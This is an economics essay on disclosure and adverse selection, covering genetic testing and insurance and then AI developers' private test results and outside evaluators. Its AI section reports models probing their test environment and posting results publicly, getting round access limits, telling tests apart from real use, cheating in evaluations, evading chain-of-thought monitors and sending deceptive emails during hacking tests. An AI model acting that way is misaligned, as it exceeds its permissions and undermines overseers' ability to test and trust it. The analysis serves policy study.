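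A polygenic index is usually much less informative about a person's risk than a test for a rare mutation, but everyone has a polygenic index. Using today's index for prostate cancer, men in the riskiest fifth of the standard class each cost more than twice as much to insure as the average man. If the other four fifths left, the insurer would have to more than double its price. Insurers can also often detect rare mutations from medical records or a family history of the disease, but these sources don't contain the information that a polygenic index adds.

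The actuarial studies therefore don't contradict Azevedo and his co-authors, since the studies cover the case where a few people learn a great deal about their risk. But the studies' reassuring conclusion isn't certain even for rare mutations. In a 2016 study for the Canadian Institute of Actuaries, Robert Howard considered known mutations for six conditions and predicted high levels of adverse selection if insurers couldn't use test results. Modellers have to assume how many carriers will be tested and how much cover they will buy, and they can easily disagree about both.

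### Arguments for and against a ban

Supporters of a ban argue that people can't choose their genes and shouldn't pay more for insurance because of them. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *New protections end genetic discrimination in life insurance* (2026) presents the new law as protection against unfair treatment and calls for similar fairness in other kinds of insurance. On this view, the higher premiums that ordinary buyers pay in Oster and her co-authors' model are acceptable because they spread the cost of bad luck.

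The fairness argument is strongest while everyone can still buy insurance. Once low-risk people have left the market, they no longer subsidise anyone. Azevedo and his co-authors conclude that a simple ban then sometimes leaves some people worse off and nobody better off, as Oster and her co-authors had found for long-term care insurance.

The other main argument is that people will avoid useful tests if they expect insurers to see the results. The Law Society Journal's *Genetic testing results now protected from life insurers* reports that more than half of the people who dropped out of a genetic testing study at Monash University did so because they were worried about affordable insurance. This shows that the fear is real, but not how common it is, because the figure leaves out the people who stayed in the study. In its 2026 review, the British government promises further work on whether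 worries about insurance affect people's willingness to be tested or to join research.

If people do avoid tests, the cost may fall on the health service. According to the NHS Genomics Education Programme, respondents to a British consultation on the code warned that the NHS might have to treat more advanced disease that a predictive test could have helped doctors find early. Insurers could also gain from a ban if more testing improved prevention and so reduced claims. Azevedo and his co-authors don't include this benefit in their calculations.

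Not all insurers oppose bans. The Law Society Journal notes that the Council of Australian Life Insurers publicly supported the new law. British insurers have long gone without requesting more exceptions, which suggests that secrecy has cost them little so far. But the UK government's review records their worry about the future. Insurers usually fix the terms of a life or critical illness policy at the start, and it may run for 50 years or more, so they couldn't raise the price for existing customers if they had underestimated the risk.

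The same review describes plans that could give many more people private information about their risks. The NHS will try out risk scores that combine genetic and other data, working with Our Future Health, a research programme that aims to recruit up to 5 million people. The government intends to make such scores part of wider population testing over time. Its code stops insurers from asking about the risks people learn this way.

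A government worried about adverse selection has options besides a total ban and no rules at all. It could let insurers ask about results only for very large policies, as Britain does for Huntington disease, or it could provide some of the insurance itself. Azevedo and his co-authors mention public provision and regulated competition among insurers as possibilities, but say that choosing well would require more research on this market.

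The right rule may also change as tests improve. Oster and her co-authors pointed out that lawmakers rarely write laws that expire when genetic information becomes too good. Regular reviews partly deal with this problem. Britain reviews its code every three years, and Australia will review its ban every five. Azevedo and his co-authors suggest that adverse selection could become a serious problem once more than half of people know their scores and the scores are more accurate than the lower estimate.

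## Showing a result, hiding it, or avoiding the test

Australia's new law stops life insurers from asking for genetic results, but an applicant may still volunteer a good one. If most people with good results did so, an insurer would have reason to suspect that applicants who volunteered nothing had bad results. Employers have the same suspicion about a graduate who leaves her grades off her CV. Economists have worked out when this suspicion is strong enough to make people reveal results they would otherwise hide. They have also asked whether people will take a test if they may have to show the result.

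### How silence unravels

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the basic argument in 1981. Suppose every party has a test score between 0 and 1, with all scores equally common and higher scores meaning lower risk. The overseer sets each party's terms to match the score it expects that party to have. A party can show its score or keep quiet, but it can't show a false one.

If nobody shows a score, the overseer expects 0.5 from everyone. Anyone with more than 0.5 can then get better terms by showing it. Once they do, the average among the silent falls to 0.25, and people with scores between 0.25 and 0.5 want to show theirs too. The average then falls to 0.125, and so on. After five rounds, only people with scores below about 0.03 are still silent. In this *unraveling of silence*, all but the worst type disclose their results step by step, because the overseer treats silence as bad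 news.

In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of teaching notes from Stanford University, Smith proves that the process can't stop early. Suppose it stopped with everyone below some cutoff T still silent. The overseer would expect a silent party to have the average score of that group, T/2. But a party just below the cutoff has a score of almost T, so she would do better by showing it. The same is true of any cutoff above zero. The argument doesn't require the scores to be spread evenly, because the average of a range of scores is always below the highest.

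Low-risk customers leave a market as it unravels. If silence about test results unravels, low-risk parties instead identify themselves by disclosing theirs, and the riskiest end up with terms that match their own risk. Private test results would then cause no adverse selection, and the law would not need to make anyone disclose them.

For this to happen, results must be verifiable, because otherwise everyone would claim a score of 0.9. Showing a result must also be free. The overseer must know that each party has a result and be suspicious of those who don't show it.

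Even a small cost of disclosure keeps some people silent. Suppose it costs 0.1 to show a score, perhaps because a laboratory charges for a certificate. A party at the cutoff T now compares T − 0.1 with T/2, so the cutoff is 0.2, or twice the fee. If the fee were 0.5 or more, nobody would pay it. Smith points out that the firms in such models would prefer to commit to never disclosing. Disclosure improves the terms for some and worsens them for others, but leaves the average unchanged. With a fee of 0.1, four fifths of the parties pay for a certificate, and as a group they gain nothing.

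A firm may also stay silent to hide good news. Smith describes models in which competitors, as well as investors, see what a firm discloses. A firm that reveals strong demand for its product may attract new rivals. In a model that Alfred Wagenhofer published in 1990, a firm may disclose only moderate news, hiding bad news from investors and very good news from competitors. If firms behave this way, an overseer who assumed the worst of every silent firm would misjudge some of the best ones.

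### Silence from people who have no result

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, wanted to explain why managers withhold information such as annual earnings forecasts. Releasing a forecast could change the company's share price but not its future earnings, so managers were not protecting a trade secret. As Smith explains, Dye's answer was that investors can't be sure a manager has any information to release, and a manager who has none can't prove it.

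Suppose each party holds a result with probability q. Parties without a result have an average score of 0.5, since nothing distinguishes them from the population as a whole. Parties with a result show it if it is above a cutoff T. The silent group therefore contains everyone without a result and everyone whose result is below T. At the cutoff, a party gets the same terms whether she shows her score or not, so T must equal the average score of the silent group:

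T = [(1 − q) × ½ + qT × T/2] / [(1 − q) + qT]

The bottom line is the size of the silent group. In the top line, the first term covers the people without a result. The second covers those hiding one, who make up a share qT of the population and have an average score of T/2. Multiplying out gives

qT² + 2(1 − q)T − (1 − q) = 0

and the solution between 0 and 1 is

T = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

The same algebra shows that the silent make up a share √(1 − q) of all parties.

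| Chance of holding a result | Cutoff | Share of all parties who are silent | Share of the silent who are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When half the parties hold a result, a party with a score of 0.05 can hide it and get the terms for a score of 0.41. Parties with no result bear part of the loss. Their average score is 0.5, but they also get the terms for 0.41 because the overseer can't tell them apart from those hiding a result. Even when 99 per cent of parties hold a result, about one in eleven of those who do can gain by hiding it.

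An overseer can't solve this problem just by being more suspicious. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that extreme scepticism is inappropriate here, because sellers who disclose nothing may have nothing to disclose. In the 50 per cent case, an overseer who assumed all silent parties were hiding bad results would be wrong about 71 per cent of them.

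It would help if people who have no test result could prove that they have none. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) considers whether a firm could hire an independent auditor to certify that it had never tested its product. The paper assumes that this isn't possible, because a private auditor has no reliable way to find out what a firm knows. A government can do better, since it can issue subpoenas and question people under oath.

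Smith also shows that when scores follow a bell curve, the chance that a party discloses does not depend on the average score or on how widely scores vary. The same is true of evenly spread scores. If they ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the cutoff would be 41 and the same share of people would stay silent. Danger alone therefore does not make an industry more likely to stay silent. The chance of disclosure depends on how likely outsiders think it is that a result exists, which also affects how they should interpret an AI developer's silence about a particular hazard.

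Smith thinks Dye's model suits drug companies, whose clinical trials produce verifiable results at times that outsiders can't predict. He is less sure that it suits earnings forecasts, because a firm presumably knows something useful about its own earnings.

### Whether people are suspicious enough

Even if the overseer knows that a result exists, she may not draw the right conclusion when she doesn't see it. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. A sender with private information decided whether to show it to a receiver, who then had to act on what she had seen. Senders showed good news and withheld bad news, although the theory predicts that they would show almost everything.

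The senders had good reason to withhold information. How much they withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about information they hadn't seen, unless they got repeated feedback on their earlier judgements.

A small change to the earlier example shows how much difference such receivers can make. Suppose every party holds a score and can show it for free, but a share n of overseers treat a silent party as average, at 0.5. The others work out correctly that the average silent score is T/2. If a party doesn't know which kind of overseer she will meet, the cutoff is

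T = n × ½ + (1 − n) × T/2, so T = n / (1 + n)

If a quarter of overseers are trusting, people with scores below 0.2 stay silent. If half are trusting, the cutoff rises to 0.33. The sceptical overseers can't prevent this, because people with low scores are willing to risk facing a sceptical overseer for the chance of getting a trusting one.

The effect of feedback suggests that experience helps people interpret missing information. An insurer that sells thousands of policies eventually sees the claims and can correct its assumptions about applicants who disclosed no test results. But a shopper may never find out what a manufacturer left off the label.

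Food labelling is one of the main examples of sellers staying silent. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, as background to their experiment on how people choose between AI systems of unknown quality. When nutrition labels were voluntary, makers of good products tended to use them, while makers of bad ones often did not. Compulsory labels then shifted demand by making the bad features visible. A food company can easily find out what is in its product, and printing a label costs little, so neither Dye's explanation nor the cost of disclosure fits this case well. More likely, many shoppers didn't treat a missing label as a bad sign.

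Company managers sometimes stay silent even when everyone knows they have the information. Smith cites a 2021 study by Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina, who found that managers on conference calls sometimes refused to answer questions about amounts of money, places and dates. They attributed the refusals to an unwillingness to reveal proprietary information. Companies frequently black out parts of the contracts they have to file with the American securities regulator. In these cases, the harm disclosure could do to the company explains the silence better than doubt about whether it has the information.

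Managers also disclose bad news more often than the theory predicts. Smith suggests they may want a reputation for openness or fear being sued for keeping quiet. The models he describes leave out these motives because they assume that managers care only about today's share price.

### Whether to test at all

In Dye's model, chance determines who has a result. But firms and people often choose whether to take a test, and their choice may depend on what they would be required to do with the result.

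Suppose a firm can test a new product before launching it. Knowing the result is worth 2 to the firm after it has paid for the test, because it can plan production better. There is a 20 per cent chance that the result will be bad, and a bad result costs the firm 100 in lost sales if it becomes public. A firm that may stay silent will test, since it gains 2 and risks nothing. If it has to disclose whatever it finds, the value of testing is

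2 − 0.2 × 100 = −18

and it won't test. Customers don't hear the bad news under either rule. But when disclosure is compulsory, the firm doesn't hear it either, so it can't use the knowledge to make its plans.

The firm would still test if skipping the test cost it more than 18, whether through a fine, a refused licence, or the loss of customers who won't buy untested products. It would also test if publishing a good result brought in more than 22.5, because good results are 80 per cent likely and 80 per cent of 22.5 is 18. Compulsory disclosure therefore discourages testing most when the public punishes bad results but doesn't reward good ones.

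Customers might also become suspicious of firms that don't test. If each firm has some idea of what a test would show, only the most confident will test under compulsory disclosure. In this example, a firm would test only if it thought the chance of a bad result was below 2 per cent. Polinsky and Shavell note that customers should then expect an untested product to cause more harm than average. This suspicion makes skipping the test more expensive, though not necessarily by as much as 18.

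In Matthews and Postlewaite's model (*Quality Testing and Disclosure*, 1985), a seller may avoid testing her product if she would have to disclose the result, but not if disclosure is voluntary. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested her product and didn't like the result, so she may as well test and show what she finds. Under a disclosure rule that everyone obeys, buyers can infer from her silence that she hasn't tested. They then treat her product as average, which gives her less reason to test it.

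### When more testing is worth having

In Matthews and Postlewaite's model, testing is free. Polinsky and Shavell add a cost for testing, which lets them ask whether the extra tests are worth paying for. In their model, each firm is the only maker of its product, and customers bear any harm the product causes.

Suppose a product costs nothing to make, and ten customers value it at amounts spread evenly from 0 to 10. The harm it causes each buyer will average either 2 or 6, with equal probability. Each customer will pay up to the value they place on the product minus the harm they expect, and the firm sets the most profitable price. The last column shows what the purchases are worth to the buyers, minus the harm, before subtracting the cost of any test.

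| Harm customers expect | Price | Units sold | Profit | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (tested, good result) | 4 | 4 | 16 | 24 |
| 4 (untested) | 3 | 3 | 9 | 13.5 |
| 6 (tested, bad result) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

If firms must disclose their results, a firm that tests earns a profit of 16 or 4, which averages 10. It would earn 9 without the test, so it will pay up to 1 to take it. Testing raises the average profit because the firm can adjust its price to what customers know.

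Now suppose firms may keep quiet about their results and no other firm has tested. A firm that gets a good result shows it and earns 16, while one that gets a bad result says nothing and still earns 9. The average is 12.5, so the firm will pay up to 3.5 for the test. If other firms start testing too, customers become more suspicious of silence and a firm without a result earns less. Once everyone else tests, a silent firm earns only 4, and a test is worth 6. Polinsky and Shavell show that, in general, the freedom to stay silent makes a firm better off if it has a result and worse off if it doesn't.

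The total benefit averages 15 if all firms test and their results become known, compared with 13.5 if none test. A test is therefore worth 1.5 to society. Suppose it costs 1.2. No firm will test under compulsory disclosure, but every firm will if silence is allowed, so allowing silence raises the net benefit from 13.5 to 13.8. If the test costs 3 instead, compulsory disclosure again prevents testing and the benefit stays at 13.5. Every firm still tests if silence is allowed, and the net benefit falls to 12.

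In this example, every firm tests, so none can hide a bad result by staying silent. In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, testing costs some firms more than others, and a silent firm with a bad result can pass for one that found testing too expensive. Customers then buy too much from firms that are hiding a high risk and too little from firms that never tested. The benefit of more frequent good news has to outweigh the harm from both mistakes and the cost of the extra tests. Polinsky and Shavell proved that either rule can be better but found no simple way to tell which is better in a given case.

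Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, had reached a firmer conclusion with an earlier model. He found that people have too much incentive to acquire information when they may keep it to themselves, and that sellers should have to disclose what they learn. One reason is that some information only reveals what something is worth, without helping anyone use it better. Suppose a homeowner pays for a survey that shows her house is sound. She gets a higher price at the buyer's expense, and the survey fee is wasted if nobody will use the house differently.

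Shavell thought buyers might need the freedom to keep silent about what they learn. A mining company that surveys a farm before making an offer may discover a valuable deposit. If it had to tell the farmer, he would raise his price. The company would then have little reason to pay for surveys, and the deposit might stay in the ground.

*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* reconsiders the case of sellers who know more than buyers even before investigating what they are selling. Compulsory disclosure then no longer gives the best possible outcome, and under some conditions voluntary disclosure does better. For example, an owner who suspects that her house has damp has a reason not to hire a surveyor if she would have to hand over the report.

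*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) found that when sellers can also choose what kind of test to take, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. The Dye example suggests why. With q at 0.5, a seller will hide any score below 0.41, so she needs to know only whether hers is higher. A pass/fail test with a pass mark of 0.41 is enough for that, and she can hide a fail as she would a low score. But buyers learn less from a pass than from a score, because they can't tell a seller at 0.45 from one at 0.95. DeMarzo and his co-authors conclude that a planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass.

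### Duties to test and liability for harm

If a government could require exactly the right tests, it could make firms disclose the results without discouraging testing. Polinsky and Shavell say that some testing requirements exist but are limited, because regulators don't know enough about products. American bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and they need not test how long the cables last. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not how toxic the smoke is. A firm can therefore comply with every rule and still avoid the test most likely to produce bad news. The same problem arises with laws that require tests of AI models.

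Another way to encourage testing is *strict liability*, under which a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers know they will be compensated, so the risk doesn't affect what they will pay, and the firm loses no sales by disclosing a bad result. The firm still wants to know the risk, because it must include the cost of the harm when it sets its price. In the example with ten customers, the test is worth 1 to the firm whether or not it has to disclose the result.

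The firm may even want to publish bad news if customers can reduce the harm themselves. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a drug that causes fewer side effects when taken with meals. A firm that has to pay for the side effects has good reason to tell customers about them and how to reduce them.

Under the *negligence* rule, a firm pays only if it was less careful than the law requires. Polinsky and Shavell assume that firms will therefore take the required care. Customers then bear any remaining harm, and the firm has the same reasons to hide bad results, or avoid looking for them, as it would with no liability. Strict liability also loses much of its effect if the firm can't pay for the harm.

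### Testing and the price of insurance

Insurance buyers have another reason to avoid tests, because a result can make their premiums uncertain. Neil Doherty and Paul Thistle analysed this in a 1996 paper on what they called endogenous information, meaning that people decide for themselves whether to learn their risk.

In the earlier example, everyone has $100 and may lose $64. Suppose a person is equally likely to be high-risk, with a 0.5 chance of the loss, or low-risk, with a 0.2 chance, and a test would tell her which. Without the test, her chance of the loss is 0.35, so full cover at a fair price costs $22.40 and leaves her with $77.60.

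If insurers can see test results, a good result leaves her with 87.2 after she pays for full cover, and a bad one leaves her with 68. These also average 77.6, but because she dislikes risk, she values the gamble the same as getting 77.3 for sure. The test therefore leaves her 0.3 worse off, even if the clinic charges nothing. Insurance would have protected her against the loss, but once she knows she is high-risk, it is too late to insure against that result.

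Now suppose insurers can't see results and keep charging everyone 35 cents per dollar of cover. If she learns she is high-risk, she buys full cover and keeps 77.6. If she learns she is low-risk, she does better without insurance, and going uninsured is worth as much to her as having 84.6 for certain. Before she takes the test, the prospect of these two outcomes is worth 81.1 to her.

| What insurers can see | Value without a test | Value with a test |
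|---|---|---|
| Every result | 77.6 | 77.3 |
| No results | 77.6 | 81.1 |

Secrecy would make the buyer want a test she would otherwise avoid. But her gain comes at the insurer's expense, and secrecy also encourages people to test, which increases the number of informed buyers who cause adverse selection.

The example leaves out medical benefits. If a test led to treatment that prevented much of the loss, she would probably take it even if insurers could see the result. The effect on insurance matters most when a result would raise her premium and do little for her health.

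### Why few people take the Huntington test

Huntington disease comes close to this case, since people who test positive can do nothing to prevent the illness. In 2008, American regulators approved a drug called tetrabenazine for the uncontrolled movements it causes. According to Oster and colleagues, the drug doesn't help with the mental symptoms, delay the disease or slow it. Patients live about 20 years on average after falling ill, becoming more and more disabled. People who want the test usually have counselling first.

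Only 5 to 10 per cent of people at risk report having taken the test, and fear of higher premiums doesn't seem to be the main reason so few do. Long-term care insurers didn't ask about the test, though some families may not have known that. If people cared only about money, many more should have taken a test whose result they could keep to themselves.

The financial gain from testing was also smaller than it might appear. An untested person with an affected parent already had good reason to buy a long-term care policy. A negative result would save her the premiums, but a positive one would mostly confirm that she should buy the policy. A positive result could also help her make other plans, such as about children or work, but she would have to live with knowing the result.

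A disclosure rule can't remove the barriers to testing that Oster and her co-authors name, the lack of a cure and the fear of bad news. The right to stay silent protects a carrier from her insurer, but she would still know the result herself. Untested people were optimistic about their chances, which suggests that many of them also had something to lose by finding out.

Because so few people take the test, an insurer would learn little from an applicant's silence about it. Suppose 10 per cent of at-risk applicants had taken the test, half of them were carriers, and every tested non-carrier showed her result. Out of 1,000 applicants, 50 would show a negative result. The other 950 would be 900 untested people, half of them carriers, and 50 people hiding a positive result. An applicant who showed nothing would have a 53 per cent chance of carrying the mutation, compared with 50 per cent before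 anyone showed a result.

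## What AI developers know and overseers do not

If an applicant doesn't show an insurer a Huntington's test result, she most likely never took the test. A government can't assume the same of a leading AI developer, because these companies test their models all the time. The government doesn't know which versions they tested, how hard the testers tried, or which results they left out.

### What a developer can see

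A developer has far more time with its models than outsiders do. Charnock and colleagues found that some evaluators get no access before release, some get less than a week, and a few get more than 20 working days. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators can also test the product once it is on sale, but its safeguards may hide what the model can do, and limits on how many questions they can ask may leave too few answers for reliable statistics.

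The developer also knows how many times it ran each test. In April 2026 AISI tried an early version of Mythos, another Anthropic model, on a simulated network attack with 32 steps. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Mythos was the first model to finish the attack and did so in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 30 per cent, a tester would have had a 70 per cent chance of seeing it fail in a single attempt and a 34 per cent chance of seeing it fail in all of three attempts. A developer that had made ten attempts could publish one of the failures, and that result would be genuine. Charnock and colleagues note that this is harder when outsiders can repeat the test on the same version of the model.

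Test results also depend on elicitation. AISI reports that AI agents show more capability when testers let them use more computing power, and that the limit testers set affects how fast the whole field seems to be advancing. According to MLex, a regulatory news service, the institute has warned that cheaper evaluations could lead developers and policymakers to underestimate what models can do. An outsider who sees only a score can't tell how much the developer spent to get it.

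Developers also have versions of their models without the usual safeguards. Testers need these versions because they learn little about whether a model could help with a cyberattack if it refuses to. Staff also use them for other work. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports a warning from Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, that companies often run models internally before much safety testing and with safeguards off. Chan thought the companies' published evaluations might not represent how they use the models.

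Finally, a developer sees what goes wrong inside the company. Ta Nea's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026), a Greek newspaper article, describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. Staff had told an internal model to share its results on Slack. The model spent an hour looking for weaknesses in its test environment, then posted the results publicly on GitHub, a website for sharing code. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had exploited software flaws, submitted real online forms and got round limits on their access to data. It said the effects were limited and involved no customer data. Outsiders know about these incidents because the companies chose to disclose them, and they cannot count any that the companies kept private.

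Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access.

| Level | What evaluators can examine | What the developer tells them | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's answers | Very little | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
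| 2 | The answers and some of the model's inner workings | A substantial amount, such as internal test results | A large improvement in capability |
| 3 | Everything, including the freedom to retrain the model | Comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

Evaluators often get no more than the first level. They may then miss a danger that the developer has already found.

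### A developer's type and its choices

In insurance theory's terms, a model's type is the harm it could do in the form people will use. That harm depends on the model's capabilities, how well its safeguards work and whether it follows its instructions. The developer knows more about all of these than the overseer does, though it may not know any of them well.

An insurance applicant decides whether to buy a policy, but a developer in a voluntary testing scheme makes several decisions, and a worrying private result could influence each of them.

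| Choice | What a developer with a worrying result could gain |
|---|---|
| Which model to submit | A weaker or better guarded version will probably get a lower score |
| When to submit it | A tester with only a few days may miss the problem, and one who starts after the launch can't prevent it |
| To whom | Some testers have less experience, fewer staff or no habit of publishing |
| Under which regime | Keeping a model for internal use, or for selected partners, may avoid checks that apply to a public release |

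Developers can have innocent reasons for all of these choices. Charnock and colleagues explain that deeper access can expose trade secrets. For example, an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word may be able to work out the model's size and design. A leaked report on how to defeat the safeguards could help attackers. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think developers could probably handle these problems with precautions common in other industries.

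A developer may refuse to submit a model for reasons other than poor test results, so a refusal is weak evidence of adverse selection. Stronger evidence would show that the developer had worse results for the models it held back than for those it submitted, and that it held them back for that reason.

### Where the comparison with insurance breaks down

An insurer works with averages over thousands of customers, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models. Suppose they make six models, three of them dangerous, and pick three for an overseer to test. If the overseer finds all three safe, that suggests the companies hid the dangerous ones, but a random pick would give the same result one time in 20. A real overseer would be even less certain, because it wouldn't know how many of the untested models were dangerous. However, dealing with so few companies lets the overseer question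 each one directly and remember how it behaved last time.

An insurer that underestimates its customers' risk loses its own money. When an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the harm falls on the hospital, which was not a party to any agreement between the developer and the overseer. The developer may pay some of the cost, depending on its liability and insurance. The overseer charges no premium that rises after each loss, so Akerlof's step-by-step collapse has no obvious counterpart here. The more likely problem is that overseers examine the safer models and miss the dangerous ones.

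A low score may only mean that the testers gave up too soon, so publishing one puts less pressure on other developers to disclose their results than a negative gene test puts on other insurance buyers. A developer with a safe model can publish its low scores, but an overseer can't easily distinguish them from the low scores of a dangerous model that nobody tested properly. The developer could make its claim more believable by letting the overseer test the model thoroughly. The overseer would learn more from this than from a published score, so refusing access would be more suspicious than withholding a score.

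A high score is usually better evidence than a low one, since a model that carries out an attack has shown that it can. Testers still have to check how it succeeded, because AISI found models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

Sometimes the developer doesn't know the model's type either. Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. In September OpenAI added a similar caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its document describing the model's abilities and safety tests. The card warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting. As in Akerlof's car market, there would be no adverse selection if both sides were equally ignorant,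 but the model could still be dangerous.

A developer can change the model itself as well as its score. It can retrain the model, add filters or restrict who may use it. OpenAI introduced stricter isolation, encrypted saved copies and closer monitoring for GPT-6 Astra, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A developer that withholds a bad result for a few weeks may be fixing the problem. But it can also make a model more capable after outsiders have tested it, so an overseer's result goes out of date much faster than the result of a gene test. When the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks, Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners.

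### When a dangerous ability is worth money

Insurance applicants gain nothing from being ill, but some customers will pay for a model that is good at finding security flaws. This affects which models a developer submits.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a chance p that an outside test will confirm a dangerous capability. Taking part brings a benefit G whatever the outcome, such as useful advice and the trust of customers. A confirmed danger costs the developer L in delays and restrictions, but it also attracts business worth V from customers who want the capability. The developer submits the model if

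G > p(L − V)

If G is 10, L is 50, and p is evenly spread from 0 to 100 per cent across models, the results are as follows.

| Value of the capability to customers, V | Models submitted | Average p among submitted models | Average p among withheld models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Those with p below 20% | 10% | 60% |
| 30 | Those with p below 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 40 or more | All | 50% | None withheld |

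With no commercial value, the overseer sees only the safest fifth of models. As the value rises, the developer submits more dangerous ones too.

The pattern reverses if routine testing is a nuisance, so that G is −2, while a confirmed ability to hack brings in contracts worth 60. The developer then gains 10p from the test and loses 2, so it submits only models with p above 20 per cent and leaves its safest models untested. Whether voluntary testing attracts safe or dangerous models therefore depends on customers as well as regulators.

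### Alarming results that developers publish

In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it feared that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI published its own findings six days after the announcement. In September, OpenAI said Astra had reached the level of hacking ability that the company calls Critical.

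These announcements show that developers do not always hide their worst results. Commercial value explains some of them better than openness does. Declaring a model too good at hacking for general release advertises it to governments and security firms, and justifies restricting it to selected customers. This explanation is weaker for biological weapons, because few legitimate customers want a model that helps novices make them.

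OpenAI also reported in its safety overview that models of Astra's class could, under adversarial conditions, evade monitoring of their *chain of thought*, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Companies rely partly on this reasoning to monitor their models. OpenAI added that the evidence came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. Customers have no reason to pay more for a model that is harder to monitor, so commercial value doesn't easily explain why OpenAI disclosed this. OpenAI may have wanted a reputation for candour or expected outside testers to find the problem anyway.

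These examples show that developers sometimes publish bad results. They don't show how often developers withhold them, because unpublished results aren't available for comparison. A system card also doesn't show how the developer chose the tests.

### Disclosure by Chinese developers

The best count of safety disclosures covers Chinese companies. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express, the firm looked for published safety results for a named model, such as tests of harmful answers, privacy or dangerous capabilities. It did not count general statements that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe.

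SemiAnalysis found such results for 31 releases, or 3.6 per cent. For 22 of these, the results came out after launch day, when people could already use the model. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public results for hacking, biological risks and loss of control.

This is evidence of silence but not of selection, because SemiAnalysis didn't measure whether the silent developers' models were more dangerous than the others. The companies may have tested privately or not at all. In Dye's model, with evenly spread scores, this much silence would arise if only about 7 per cent of releases had a result that the developer could show or hide. Another likely cause is that developers had little reason to publish. SemiAnalysis explains that China's binding rules mostly cover applications and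 their effects on users, and don't require developers to assess or publish the risks of a model's capabilities.

The 3.6 per cent figure is also hard to interpret because SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent count for American companies, which have published safety documents for some major releases but perhaps not for minor ones. Counting all releases since 2021 also gives a small early model the same weight as a powerful recent one.

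Judged by what outsiders know about hacking ability, the companies that published more had more dangerous models than the silent ones, which is the opposite of what simple adverse selection would predict. AISI found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A joint assessment by the British and American institutes found that a third, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American models. This doesn't prove that danger leads to disclosure, because the two countries' laws and markets also differ.

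Anyone can download and run open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, so overseers could test them without the developers' help. A developer's silence about its test results therefore matters less after such a model is released, but before release only the developer can test it.

### Which models the British institute could test

AISI has no power to demand a model, so its access should reveal something about developers' choices. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a British minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable, a related Anthropic model, before their release.

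On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to AISI. The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, reported that this was the first time AISI had not received a major model before its launch, although comparable American organisations got access. Anthropic gave no public reason at first. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described British fears that only the US government would be able to review the most advanced models.

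Anthropic had a possible motive for hiding the model. A month earlier, AISI had reported that AI agents took 19 actions to try to compromise real people and organisations during its hacking tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The actions included creating fake identities on GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Anthropic could reasonably have expected a test of the next version to bring more bad publicity.

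Politico gave a different explanation on 24 September. It reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the American government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior official, who said the White House asked this because "they're American companies" and because this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

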